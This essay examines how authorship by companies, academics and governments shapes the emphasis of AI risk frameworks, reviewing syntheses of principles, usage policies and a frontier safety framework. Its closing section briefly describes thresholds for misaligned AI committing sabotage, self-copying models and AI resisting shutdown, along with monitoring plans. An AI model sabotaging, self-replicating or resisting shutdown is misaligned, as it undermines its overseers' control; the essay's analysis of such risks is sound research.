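# How authorship by industry, academia and government shapes the emphasis of AI risk frameworks

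## What an AI risk framework is, who counts as its author, and how emphasis is measured

An AI risk framework is a published document that lists or sorts the risks of artificial intelligence. Companies, universities, governments and non-profit bodies all write them, and the documents differ considerably in what they cover. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 such documents and sorted their contents into 24 kinds of risk. The documents covered an average of 8 kinds each, with a range of 1 to 20.

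A common hypothesis is that authorship explains much of this difference: companies stress misuse, academics stress fairness and social harm, and safety researchers stress loss of control. Testing it requires first deciding which documents count, who counts as their author, and what it means for a document to stress a risk. None of these decisions is obvious, and a different choice can reverse the result.

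### Genres of framework

Slattery and colleagues included only documents that propose their own classification and range across sectors. That rule is sensible for a database, but it leaves out most company policies and laws, which also list risks and often matter more in practice. A wider definition includes any document that sorts or lists the risks of AI. Five genres of document make up most of the field.

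A statement of principles sets out the values that an organisation wants AI to respect. One example is the five AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Such a statement identifies risks indirectly, since a principle of fairness implies a worry about discrimination. A research taxonomy classifies risks in scholarly form. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), for example, sorts 70 kinds of risk into 10 categories. It was written at an auditing firm, so research taxonomies do not always come from universities. A usage policy, such as Anthropic's, lists what customers may not do with a company's models.

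In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer specifies the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities in its strongest models. Google's Frontier Safety Framework is an example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces this type of framework to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first examples; more than a dozen firms have followed. The last type is law or official guidance. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a law, while the AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023 is voluntary guidance.

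A document's genre limits its content, whatever its author's views. A usage policy addresses customers, so most of its entries are things that customers might do wrong. Frontier safety frameworks are designed to cover only harms that are severe, large in scale and hard to reverse, which leaves out most discrimination. Comparing companies' usage policies with academics' taxonomies therefore means comparing two genres as well as two kinds of author.

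A synthesis is a study that collects many frameworks and codes their content by one scheme. The repository of Slattery and colleagues is a synthesis that also produced a new research taxonomy. They extracted 1,725 risks from the documents they collected and could place 1,506 of them in their scheme of harms. The others lacked the necessary detail or did not describe a risk.

### Three families of risk

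Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, such as fraud, cyberattacks, propaganda or weapons development. Social harm covers discrimination, inequality, job loss, loss of privacy and similar harm to groups or institutions, often without anyone intending it. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some authors define it much more narrowly. For example, the South Korean internet company Naver defines it as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", in a safety framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes.

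The families overlap. Slattery and colleagues have a category for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or weapons development, and they note that the resulting mass harm could come from malicious people, a system at odds with human goals, or a system failure. One coder might therefore file a warning about such a system under misuse and another under loss of control. "Privacy" is also ambiguous. It may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, which is a social harm, or to freedom from government surveillance, which the repository files under misuse when the surveillance is malicious. Some risks fit none of the families, including unreliable performance and the welfare of AI systems themselves. The share of frameworks found to "cover misuse" depends on how coders classify such cases.

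### Who counts as the author

Author type is the class of body to which a reader attributes a document: industry, academia, government or non-profit. A reader can base this on at least four things: the first author's employer, the publisher, the funder, or the parties the drafters consulted. The choice hardly matters for a company's own usage policy, but it matters more for government documents, because public bodies often draft through task forces, hearings and comment periods, and a text published by a ministry can therefore include wording from companies or campaign groups.

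*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2023), a taxonomy by ethics researchers, can be classed as an industry document by employer or an academic one by publisher. Eight of its eleven authors gave Google as an affiliation, and the other three gave only universities. The first author listed both Google Research and a laboratory at the Australian National University. The paper appeared at a scholarly conference. It reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and identified five kinds of harm: demeaning portrayals of groups, unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some groups, harm between individuals, and harm to society at large. Because these are mostly social harms, the paper supports the claim that academics stress social harm if it is classed by publisher, but counts against the claim that companies stress misuse if it is classed by employer.

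Readers often resolve such cases without noticing. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) credits a widely used taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues to "DeepMind", the Google laboratory where most of them worked. This makes the taxonomy look like an industry framework. Malicious use is one of its six groups of risk, alongside groups such as misinformation and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

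The Frontier Model Forum is hard to classify because of its legal form. Its *Our mission* page describes a non-profit, established in 2023, that does no lobbying. Member firms fund its work through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board. When it issued its risk taxonomy in June 2025, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. According to the IRS, the federal tax authority, this section exempts business leagues, including trade associations, which promote a common business interest without earning profits for any owner. Coding by legal form would group the Forum's taxonomy with the work of charities and campaign groups, while coding by funding or board membership would group it with industry. Funding seems the better choice for testing the claim, which is about whose priorities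 shape the list. Studies have differed in how they classify such organisations. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) grouped a technology trade association with academia and non-profits, but put OpenAI, which then called itself a non-profit, under industry.

The label "safety researcher" identifies people by their research community, which shares questions, venues and citations, rather than by their employer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared two such communities in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For AI ethics, they used the full proceedings of the field's two main conferences, a total of 1,775 papers. Shelby and colleagues presented at one of these conferences, so the ethics corpus includes their paper, which was written mostly by Google staff. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended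 an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers. Neither corpus separates company staff from university staff, and Kasirzadeh lists affiliations with both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

The three-part claim thus mixes two classifications: employer (company or university) and research community (safety or fairness). Someone who studies loss of control at OpenAI is both a company author and a safety researcher, and her taxonomy would support the claim's prediction about safety researchers but contradict its prediction about companies. A fair test has to record employer and community separately. It could then compare, for example, the risks listed by safety researchers at companies with those listed by safety researchers at universities. If the lists do not differ, employer explains little about which risks safety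 researchers list.

### Four measures of emphasis

Emphasis is the weight that a framework gives a risk relative to other risks. The simplest measure is whether the document mentions the risk at all. A document's breadth is the number of topics on a fixed list that it mentions. Zeng and colleagues counted mentions by keyword, which is quick but crude. They note that "race" can mean an arms race in one document and a ground of discrimination in another. Mentions also reveal little about differences in emphasis when nearly every document includes the risk. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues coded 36 statements of principles by hand and, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, found fairness in all 36 and privacy in 97% of them. Counting mentions in those documents therefore couldn't show that one kind of author stressed fairness more than another.

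Depth is how fully a document treats its topics. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, gave each of 25 topics a score of 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document touched on it in passing, and 2 if the treatment was substantive. A substantive topic had a section or principle to itself, or else the document offered at least two of the following: a definition, a case for the topic's importance, and a recommendation. The depth of a document is its average score over all 25 topics. Since absent topics count as zero, the figure partly repeats breadth:

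depth = (breadth ÷ number of topics on the list) × (average score of the topics present)

A document can therefore come out shallow because it leaves topics out, even if it treats the remaining ones thoroughly.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, apply the same two words, breadth and depth, to a risk across many documents. Breadth is the share of 684 US federal documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of those documents that cover it well. Good coverage requires a clear description of countermeasures, typically a paragraph or more, so a detailed account of the risk alone would not qualify.

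Relative rank orders risks by score within one document or group of documents. This removes the advantage of length, since a fifty-page national strategy can outscore a two-page corporate statement on every topic and still rank misuse near the bottom of its own list. Order of appearance is an easy but doubtful substitute for rank. Naver's framework discusses loss of control before misuse, which may reflect a priority or only the order of drafting.

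The remaining measure is action, meaning what a document commits somebody to do about a risk. A statement of principles can discuss a danger for a whole page without committing anyone to act on it. Commitments are easiest to see in frontier safety frameworks, because most of them use thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes two, applied in sequence. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario where the model might help someone develop a biological weapon. When a model reaches that threshold, the developer may have to assess it more rigorously and add safeguards. The second threshold concerns the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and determines whether the developer can deploy the model or train it further.

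### Two invented documents

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Documents A and B are each a page or two long. A coder scores each document on ten topics, using the 0, 1 or 2 scale of Schiff and colleagues.

| Topic | Family | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Misuse | 1 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | 1 | 2 |
| Weapons | Misuse | 1 | 2 |
| Discrimination | Social harm | 1 | 2 |
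| Loss of privacy | Social harm | 1 | 2 |
| Job loss | Social harm | 0 | 2 |
| Inequality | Social harm | 0 | 1 |
| Damage to elections | Social harm | 0 | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Loss of control | 0 | 2 |
| AI resisting shutdown | Loss of control | 0 | 1 |

Document A has a breadth of 5 and a depth of 0.5, while Document B has a breadth of 9 and a depth of 1.5. Document A invites users to report abuse. Document B recommends further study of most of its topics and contains one binding clause, which bars developers from releasing a model that gives real help with weapons until safeguards are in place.

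A stresses misuse more than B by mention, because all three misuse topics appear in A and only two appear in B. B stresses it more by depth, since the misuse topics average 1.33 in B and 1.0 in A. A is ahead again by rank, because misuse comes first in A, above social harm (0.4) and loss of control (0), but last in B, below social harm (1.6) and loss of control (1.5). B is ahead by action, because its only obligation concerns misuse.

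If a company wrote A and a university group wrote B, the claim that companies stress misuse more than academics do is true by mention and rank, but not by depth or action. No single measure is right for every purpose. Rank is probably closest to the ordinary meaning of "stress", because it compares risks with one another, but action is the better measure for a reader who wants to know what a developer will do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

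## Sector differences in statements of AI principles

Companies, governments and non-profit bodies all published many statements of AI principles between 2016 and 2019, so the sectors are easiest to compare in this genre. Two early syntheses, one from 2018 and one from 2021, compared them. Both cover only documents published before August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, but they are still the most direct tests of whether sectors differ. Their results fit the three-part claim poorly. In the larger study, non-governmental groups gave more attention to misuse than companies did, and companies ranked fairness high among their own concerns.

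### Counting words in 27 statements

Zeng and colleagues compared 27 proposals in 2018, of which thirteen came from academia and non-profits, four from governments and ten from companies. The researchers chose ten topics, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and listed keywords for each. They searched for variants of the keywords using word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. A program ranked candidate words by their closeness to each keyword, and the researchers accepted candidates from the top of the ranking until they reached one with an obviously different meaning. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness".

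They then used t-tests to compare how often each group mentioned each topic. They marked a difference as significant if there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing one at least that large when the groups did not really differ. Companies mentioned collaboration more than the other groups, and privacy and security less. Governments mentioned security more, and accountability significantly less than the academic and non-profit group.

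Only part of this bears on risk. Collaboration is not a risk, and none of the ten topics is misuse or job loss. The closest topic to misuse is security. Its keywords include "cyberattack" and "hacks", but a keyword count cannot distinguish attacks on AI systems from attacks that use them. As a rough proxy for misuse, the security count suggests that companies stressed misuse less than others did, contrary to the claim.

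The sample is too small to support many conclusions, especially about governments. With only four government documents, one unusual document could shift the government average considerably. Two of the four came from the same Japanese ministry, and the others came from the UK House of Lords and a European advisory group on ethics. The ten company documents are also less varied than they look, since Microsoft and IBM each supplied two. A standard t-test assumes that documents are independent, but two from the same ministry or company are not.

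The grouping is also debatable. Zeng and colleagues placed two organizations with close ties to industry among academia and non-profits: the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represents technology companies, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded. Moving both to industry would leave eleven documents in one group and twelve in the other, and could change either average. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists a document from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, under "industry association", whereas Zeng and colleagues counted the society's principles with academia and non-profits.

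Some of the reported differences may also be due to chance. Three groups can be compared in three pairs, which makes 30 comparisons across ten topics. If the researchers tested all 30 at the 5% level and no real differences existed, they should expect about 1.5 significant results by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it here to about 0.17%. Zeng and colleagues mention no correction. They describe differences on four topics, so one or two could easily be noise, and readers can't tell which from the paper.

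### Breadth, drafting and law in 112 documents

Schiff and colleagues studied a much larger collection, 112 documents from 25 countries, chosen from 224 candidates. All were published between January 2016 and July 2019 and available in English. The team coded them by hand rather than with keyword lists. Daniel Schiff, the first author, scored every document on 25 topics, and one of his three colleagues scored each one independently. The two coders then compared scores and took unresolved disagreements to the whole team. These discussions lasted more than 40 hours.

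The researchers grouped organizations into three sectors. The public sector included national governments and intergovernmental bodies, the private sector consisted mostly of for-profit companies, and the non-governmental sector consisted of universities, professional associations and advocacy groups. The table gives the main results, with one row calculated from the others.

| Measure | Public | Private | Non-governmental |
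|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 26 | 32 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 14 | 46 |
| Breadth (topics out of 25) | 16.6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Depth (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Average score of topics present (calculated) | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| Detailed engagement with law | More than half | One in five | One in three |

Company documents covered about three fewer topics than the average document, a gap of roughly one standard deviation. Public-sector and non-governmental documents resembled each other more than either resembled company documents.

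Companies also drafted their documents differently. Schiff and colleagues called a process closed if a single organisation or small committee wrote the document, semi-open if several organisations or a moderate number of people took part, and participatory if many did, for example through workshops or a public comment period. About three-quarters of company documents had a closed process, whereas half of public documents were participatory and about another quarter were semi-open. Non-governmental documents were similar to public ones. The coders relied on the drafting details given in each document, so a company that consulted widely but didn't mention it would count as closed.

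Each document also received a score for engagement with law: 0 if it ignored law or mentioned it only in general terms, 1 if it named a relevant law, and 2 if it discussed how a specific law applied to AI. The last row of the table counts only documents that scored 2. Schiff and colleagues treat this score as an imperfect sign of seriousness, because many public bodies were writing in preparation for regulation, while companies were mostly addressing customers and other outsiders.

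### What each sector stressed

Governments paid more attention than other sectors to unemployment and economic growth, but did not give similar attention to inequality or human rights. Many presented innovation as the main goal and ethical problems as side issues. Non-governmental groups paid more attention than companies to accountability, misuse and hostile use, misinformation, and explainability, meaning whether people can understand how a system reached its output.

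Companies rarely had the highest average score on any topic, so their priorities appear only when topics are ranked within each sector. In those rankings, companies gave relatively high places to social responsibility and trust, bias and fairness, transparency, consent, and deception and manipulation. Schiff and colleagues suggest that organisations concentrate on what they see as their own responsibility, and *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (2020) does advise them to leave the future of work and autonomous weapons to governments.

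Non-governmental groups emphasised misuse more than companies did, and fairness was a leading topic in every sector. This is close to the opposite of the claim that companies stress misuse and academics stress fairness. Non-governmental groups did give bias and fairness more prominence than governments did, which slightly supports the claim, but the comparison with companies does not support it.

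The study is a weak test of what academics think, though, because it excluded ordinary academic research and grouped universities' statements with those of campaigners and professional bodies. An average for that group would hide the difference between a university that wrote mainly about discrimination and a campaign group that wrote mainly about surveillance.

Neither synthesis treats safety researchers as a group, so they are even harder to find in this evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, urges caution about self-improving AI systems in its Asilomar principles. Zeng and colleagues averaged the Asilomar principles with those of a trade union federation and a Japanese academic society. They also found that most of the 27 proposals they studied did not discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence.

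The later study, by Schiff and colleagues, found much the same. Artificial general intelligence and existential threats, coded as one topic, were among the least covered of the 25. Most of the documents that raised the topic, including a 2016 White House report and an Austrian government paper, called such concerns uncertain or unrealistic and said they should not be a current priority. Coverage was low in all three sectors, so author type, as these studies define it, explained little about how much the documents covered loss of control. This does not show whether safety researchers differed from everyone else.

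The rankings need the same statistical caution as the earlier keyword counts. Three pairs of sectors and 25 topics allow 75 comparisons, and Schiff and colleagues mostly discuss differences in average scores and ranks, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The finding that governments are interested in employment is better supported, since another synthesis, discussed below, also found it.

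The studies disagree about privacy. Zeng and colleagues found in 2018 that companies mentioned it less than others did, while Schiff and colleagues, in an April 2021 summary of their own study, say companies gave it greater attention. Different definitions of privacy do not explain the disagreement, because the earlier study's keyword list for privacy included consent, which companies also ranked relatively high in the later study. However, the studies also used different measures, and a company can mention privacy less often than a government does and still rank it above most of its own other concerns. The later result deserves more weight because it rests on 26 company documents instead of ten, and on human reading instead of keywords. Either way, the 2018 finding is not good evidence that companies avoid the subject.

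### The effect of document length

Company documents were on average about a third as long as the others, so some of the difference in breadth may reflect length rather than the authors' concerns.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every page has the same small chance of raising any given topic on the list, independently of the other pages. The expected breadth of a document with *L* pages is then

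breadth = 25 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*)

where *p* is the chance per page. A 14-page document that covers 12 topics implies a *p* of about 4.6%. At that rate a 39-page document would cover about 21 topics, well above the 16.6 that public documents actually covered. Length alone could therefore produce a gap larger than the one that Schiff and colleagues found. The model exaggerates, since real authors return to the same topics as they write more, and some topics are much more popular than others. Non-governmental documents were also longer than public ones and slightly narrower, so length can't be the only influence.

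The coding rules partly corrected for document length. In a one-page code of ethics, a single clear sentence could count as substantive treatment of a topic, so brevity did not automatically lower the topic's score.

Companies treated the topics they raised about as fully as governments did. The sectors' average depth scores differ because absent topics pull the averages down. Without those topics, the average score is 0.76 ÷ (12 ÷ 25), or about 1.58, for companies, compared with about 1.54 for public bodies and 1.65 for non-governmental groups. These figures are approximations from sector averages, but they are close to the range of about 1.5 to 1.63 that Schiff and colleagues report in a footnote.

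Length could also affect the other two measures, because a two-page statement has little space to explain how a specific law applies or to describe the workshops that preceded it. Schiff and colleagues found that closed drafting and little engagement with law were associated with low breadth and depth. But they analyzed one variable at a time in their regressions, so they could not separate the effect of a closed process from that of a short document. They describe these results as inconclusive about cause.

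Whether to correct for length depends on the question. Companies choose how much to publish, and the raw figure of 12 is the relevant one for a reader who relies on a company's statement, because that reader learns about fewer topics. The raw figure is unfair to companies as a measure of whether they care about fewer risks, and comparing documents of similar length would be much better. The researchers published their dataset, so others could attempt this comparison.

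Document length affects differences in rank less, but genre can still affect them. The public documents included national AI strategies, such as those of China, India and Finland, and a national strategy is partly an economic plan. Governments might write less about jobs and growth in a short statement of principles, and companies might write more about them in a long policy report.

### Agreement on the main principles

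Other researchers looked at much the same material and emphasised how similar it was. The best-known example is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, universities and others. They sorted the contents into eleven principles and found that five of these appeared in more than half of the documents:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
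|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity, which mostly concerned the labour market, in six. The researchers described the five common principles as a sign of emerging global convergence. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues similarly found a "normative core" of shared themes.

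Schiff and colleagues also found five topics that were prominent in all three sectors: social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. The sectors differed on less prominent topics, such as unemployment and misuse. These findings are not entirely independent of the earlier collection of 84 documents, because Schiff and colleagues used it to check that their own collection was complete.

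Broad categories also make agreement easier to find. In the coding scheme of Jobin and colleagues, non-maleficence covers safety, security, protection and the prevention of harm. A company that warned only about hackers and a government that warned only about unsafe vehicles would both count as supporting it, so the category can't show which sector stresses misuse. Schiff and colleagues used 25 narrower topics, which gave them a better chance of detecting disagreement.

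Jobin and colleagues found that documents differed in their interpretation of the same principle, their reasons for considering it important, whom it applied to and how to implement it. Some of these differences were between sectors. Companies referred to discrimination significantly less than to fairness or bias. Bias can sound like a technical fault in a dataset, while discrimination is a wrong done to a person and often illegal, so a company can rank fairness high and still mean something narrower by it than a civil rights group does.

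Public bodies particularly emphasised the labour market, which matches the later finding about unemployment. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits for transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues present these contrasts as observations from close reading, without a table of scores by sector, so the contrasts support the general direction of Schiff's results but not the size of any difference.

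Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, was more sceptical about the convergence, arguing that consensus on high-level principles can hide deep political and normative disagreement. He also pointed out that AI development lacks the shared aims, established professional norms and legal accountability of medicine, whose ethical principles these statements resemble. On this view, two organisations that both endorse fairness may have agreed on very little, so shared headings seem to be weak evidence that their frameworks have the same emphasis.

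### What company principles left out

The strongest statement of a sector difference comes from a broad literature review, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024). Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues compared statements of principles against a list of ten problems and some more specific topics. They found that principles written by industry entirely omitted the future shock to the labour market, the regulation of AI, and environmental sustainability, and that governments gave too little attention to geopolitics and international cooperation.

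The finding about industry rests on only four of the 18 sets of principles listed in the paper's supplement. These came from OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, which represent three corporate groups because DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company. The list includes no firms that mainly sell business software or consumer electronics, such as SAP or Sony.

A sample of four documents can easily miss a fairly common topic. If a quarter of all company statements mentioned job losses, four statements picked at random would all omit the subject about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Schiff and colleagues read 26 company documents and report that some private organisations expressed concern about unemployment, although they may have regarded it as a problem for governments to solve. One in five company documents also discussed a specific law in detail. "Entirely omit" is therefore accurate for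 four prominent AI developers but too strong for industry as a whole.

A weaker version of the finding is credible. Companies paid little attention to employment in both studies, and Jobin and colleagues also noticed that governments were more interested in it. The evidence on the environment is weaker because sustainability was uncommon everywhere. Only 14 of 84 guidelines mentioned it, so its absence from four company documents is little evidence about companies in particular.

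Leech and colleagues also noted that Google and DeepMind explicitly ruled out work on AI-enabled weapons and surveillance systems, while most other documents either ignored the issue or stopped short of a ban. This is a rare case of companies going further than others on something close to misuse. Judged by commitments, the two companies stressed these dangers more than most governments and non-profits did. This is compatible with the larger study's finding that non-governmental groups gave misuse more attention on average, which is a different measure. The claim that companies stress misuse usually refers to their warnings about what outsiders might do with their products, rather than promises about their own projects.

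The review found little about dangerous capabilities or future AI systems in any sector's principles, which agrees with the two earlier studies. However, the studies again draw on some of the same few well-known statements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. At least seven of the 18 issuers, including three of the four companies, also appear in Zeng and colleagues' 2018 sample.

### Documents published since 2022

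No study appears to have repeated the sector comparison on statements published from 2023 to 2026. The nearest later synthesis is *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a review of 200 guidelines and recommendations. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, the documents date from 2014 to 2022 and come from 37 countries, and the researchers also examined which types of organisation had produced them. Transparency and security were among the most common principles. The collection is larger and more international than earlier ones, but it ends at about the time chatbots came into wide use.

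More recent work has asked different questions. Hung and colleagues, for instance, studied 684 US federal documents but no company documents. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) reports that companies are adopting AI quickly while internal controls, reporting and attention to social and environmental impacts often lag. That fits the older finding that company principles neglected the environment. However, the report has no government or academic group for comparison, and it covers businesses in many industries that use AI, rather than the developers whose principles Leech and colleagues read.

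Anyone repeating the 2021 study today would also have to decide whether to include frontier safety frameworks, in which leading developers now set out their views on severe risks. These frameworks did not exist when Schiff and colleagues collected their documents. A new comparison limited to statements of principles would miss much of what companies now publish about misuse. Including the frameworks would add far more material about weapons and cyberattacks, but part of the increase would come from the change in the type of document studied.

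## Company documents and the emphasis on misuse

Companies publish statements of principles, usage policies, frontier safety frameworks and research, and publicly traded companies must also describe their risks to investors. The claim that companies stress misuse is true of usage policies, almost by definition. It is only partly true of frontier safety frameworks, some of which now treat loss of control as a separate danger, and it describes company research poorly.

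### Usage policies

A developer's usage policy can forbid landlords from using its chatbot to reject tenants because of their race. But the policy has no natural place for a warning that the chatbot itself might rate some tenants lower because of patterns in its training data. Usage policies do list discrimination and loss of privacy, but as forbidden uses, so a researcher coding the policies could classify them as either misuse or social harm.

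*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares such policies with government rules. The researchers coded 16 policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Baidu, along with eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China. They arranged the company policies into 13 sets because some companies spread their rules over several documents. They read every line without help from language models and built their categories from the documents' wording. They identified 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 categories and then into broader families.

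The total of 314 risks is a poor measure of emphasis because the researchers counted every combination of a discriminatory activity and a protected trait as a separate risk. This produced 60 entries on discrimination, and much the same method produced 72 on privacy, so the two topics make up 132 entries, or 42% of the total. The 45 categories are a fairer basis for comparison, and the table shows some of the clearest contrasts among them.

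| Category | Company policies that cover it | Governments that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | All 13 sets | EU, US and China |
| Harassment | All 13 sets | Not all three |
| Child sexual abuse content | 12 of 13 sets | Not all three |
| Violations of specific rights, such as intellectual property | 7 of 13 sets | EU, US and China |
| Unsafe autonomous operation of systems | 6 of 13 sets | EU, US and China |
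| Unfair market practices | DeepSeek and Baidu only | EU, US and China |
| Disruption of social order | DeepSeek and Baidu only | China only |
| Disempowerment of workers | None | US only |

The right-hand column is slightly uncertain, because the paper gives the number of categories common to all three jurisdictions as seven but names ten.

Most of the misuse that companies agree on is familiar from social media moderation. All 13 sets of policies cover privacy violations, harassment and crime in general, and all but one cover the sale of sexual content and the celebration of other people's suffering. More than ten also cover attacks on computer systems.

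Governments more consistently addressed the operation of systems without a human in the loop. This is the category closest to loss of control, but the resemblance is limited because it mainly concerns customers who automate recklessly. The clearest gap in the company policies is work. A US executive order of October 2023 warned against AI that worsens job quality, encourages undue surveillance of workers or disrupts the labour force, and no company policy covered any of this. Companies also wrote little about employment in their statements of principles. The omission is easier to explain in a usage policy, because banning customers from replacing workers would remove one of the main reasons to buy the product.

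*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* also reports that company policies include more categories of risk than government rules. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and the image-model developer Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 categories, while EU and Chinese rules each covered 23, or about half. Three features of the study exaggerate this difference. The researchers chose companies with detailed policies and left out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because their rules were too general. They also pooled nine companies for the overall comparison. Finally, a law can prohibit a broad class of conduct in one sentence, while a usage policy tends to give examples.

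Counting obligations instead of mentions changes the comparison again. The EU's 23 categories include risks that appear only in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose, and only seven of the categories carry mandatory requirements under the AI Act. Company policies bind customers in principle, but a developer has little means of enforcing them if it lets people download a model and run it on their own machines.

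Some of a company's apparent emphasis comes from the law where it operates. DeepSeek and Baidu covered more than 90% of the 20 categories in China's 2023 rules for generative AI, including content that undermines state authority, which Western companies did not mention. DeepSeek, the only company that offered services in all three jurisdictions, had the broadest coverage.

Policies also varied within a single company. OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped earlier entries on military uses and depictions of violence, covered system security more briefly, and added detail on political manipulation. Meta's licence for its Llama models was more detailed than the terms for its chatbot service. DeepSeek's model licence was shorter than its platform rules and covered only 5 of 17 categories of harmful content in detail, while the platform rules covered nearly all of them. All of these policies date from 2024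 or earlier, so the exact counts are out of date, but documents of this type still have the same limits.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The same researchers left out frontier safety frameworks because they govern what a developer does with its models rather than what customers may do. The frameworks are therefore a better test of which dangers companies take seriously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, contains four thresholds. Two concern weapons, one concerns AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and one concerns automating research.

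| Risk | Threshold | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters against dangerous requests, access controls, tests for ways around the filters, security measures |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop them | Equally strong protection over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
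| Misaligned AI | A system with wide access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Published reports on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automated research | AI can replace the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, security research, outside review |
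| Cyberattacks | None of their own | |
| Manipulation of the public | None | |
| Concentration of power | None of its own | |
| Discrimination and job loss | None | |

Misuse therefore accounts for half of the thresholds and part of another, the threshold for automated research, which covers several dangers. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this level show that neither outsiders nor its own employees, including the chief executive, can use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic also justifies the threshold by the danger of sudden changes in the global balance of power, so concentration of power gets some attention.

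The absence of cyberattacks is surprising for a company that supposedly stresses misuse. Discrimination and job loss are missing because the policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic writes that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. A reader can therefore infer from the framework alone that discrimination does not affect decisions under this policy, but not that the company ignores it.

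The threshold for automated research also shows how exact some of these definitions have become. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Dramatic acceleration means two years' worth of progress in one year, measured at the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. Progress compounds, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, because computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9² = 81, not 18.

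Thresholds are weaker evidence of action than they appear. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. For misaligned AI, the company's plan consists mostly of monitoring and reporting. Under the stricter industry recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

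Some firmer commitments remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development of a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that it is ahead of every rival in developing one. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its relevant rivals have strong safety measures. In practice, the July policy puts more weight on weapons than on misalignment, because the weapons thresholds come with specific safeguards that the company already maintains.

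The policy has covered loss of control since its first version, in September 2023, which had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint that triggers further evaluation, and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that if a model had crossed a later version of the research threshold, the company would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals. In February 2026 the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage because confidently ruling the threshold out had become difficult.

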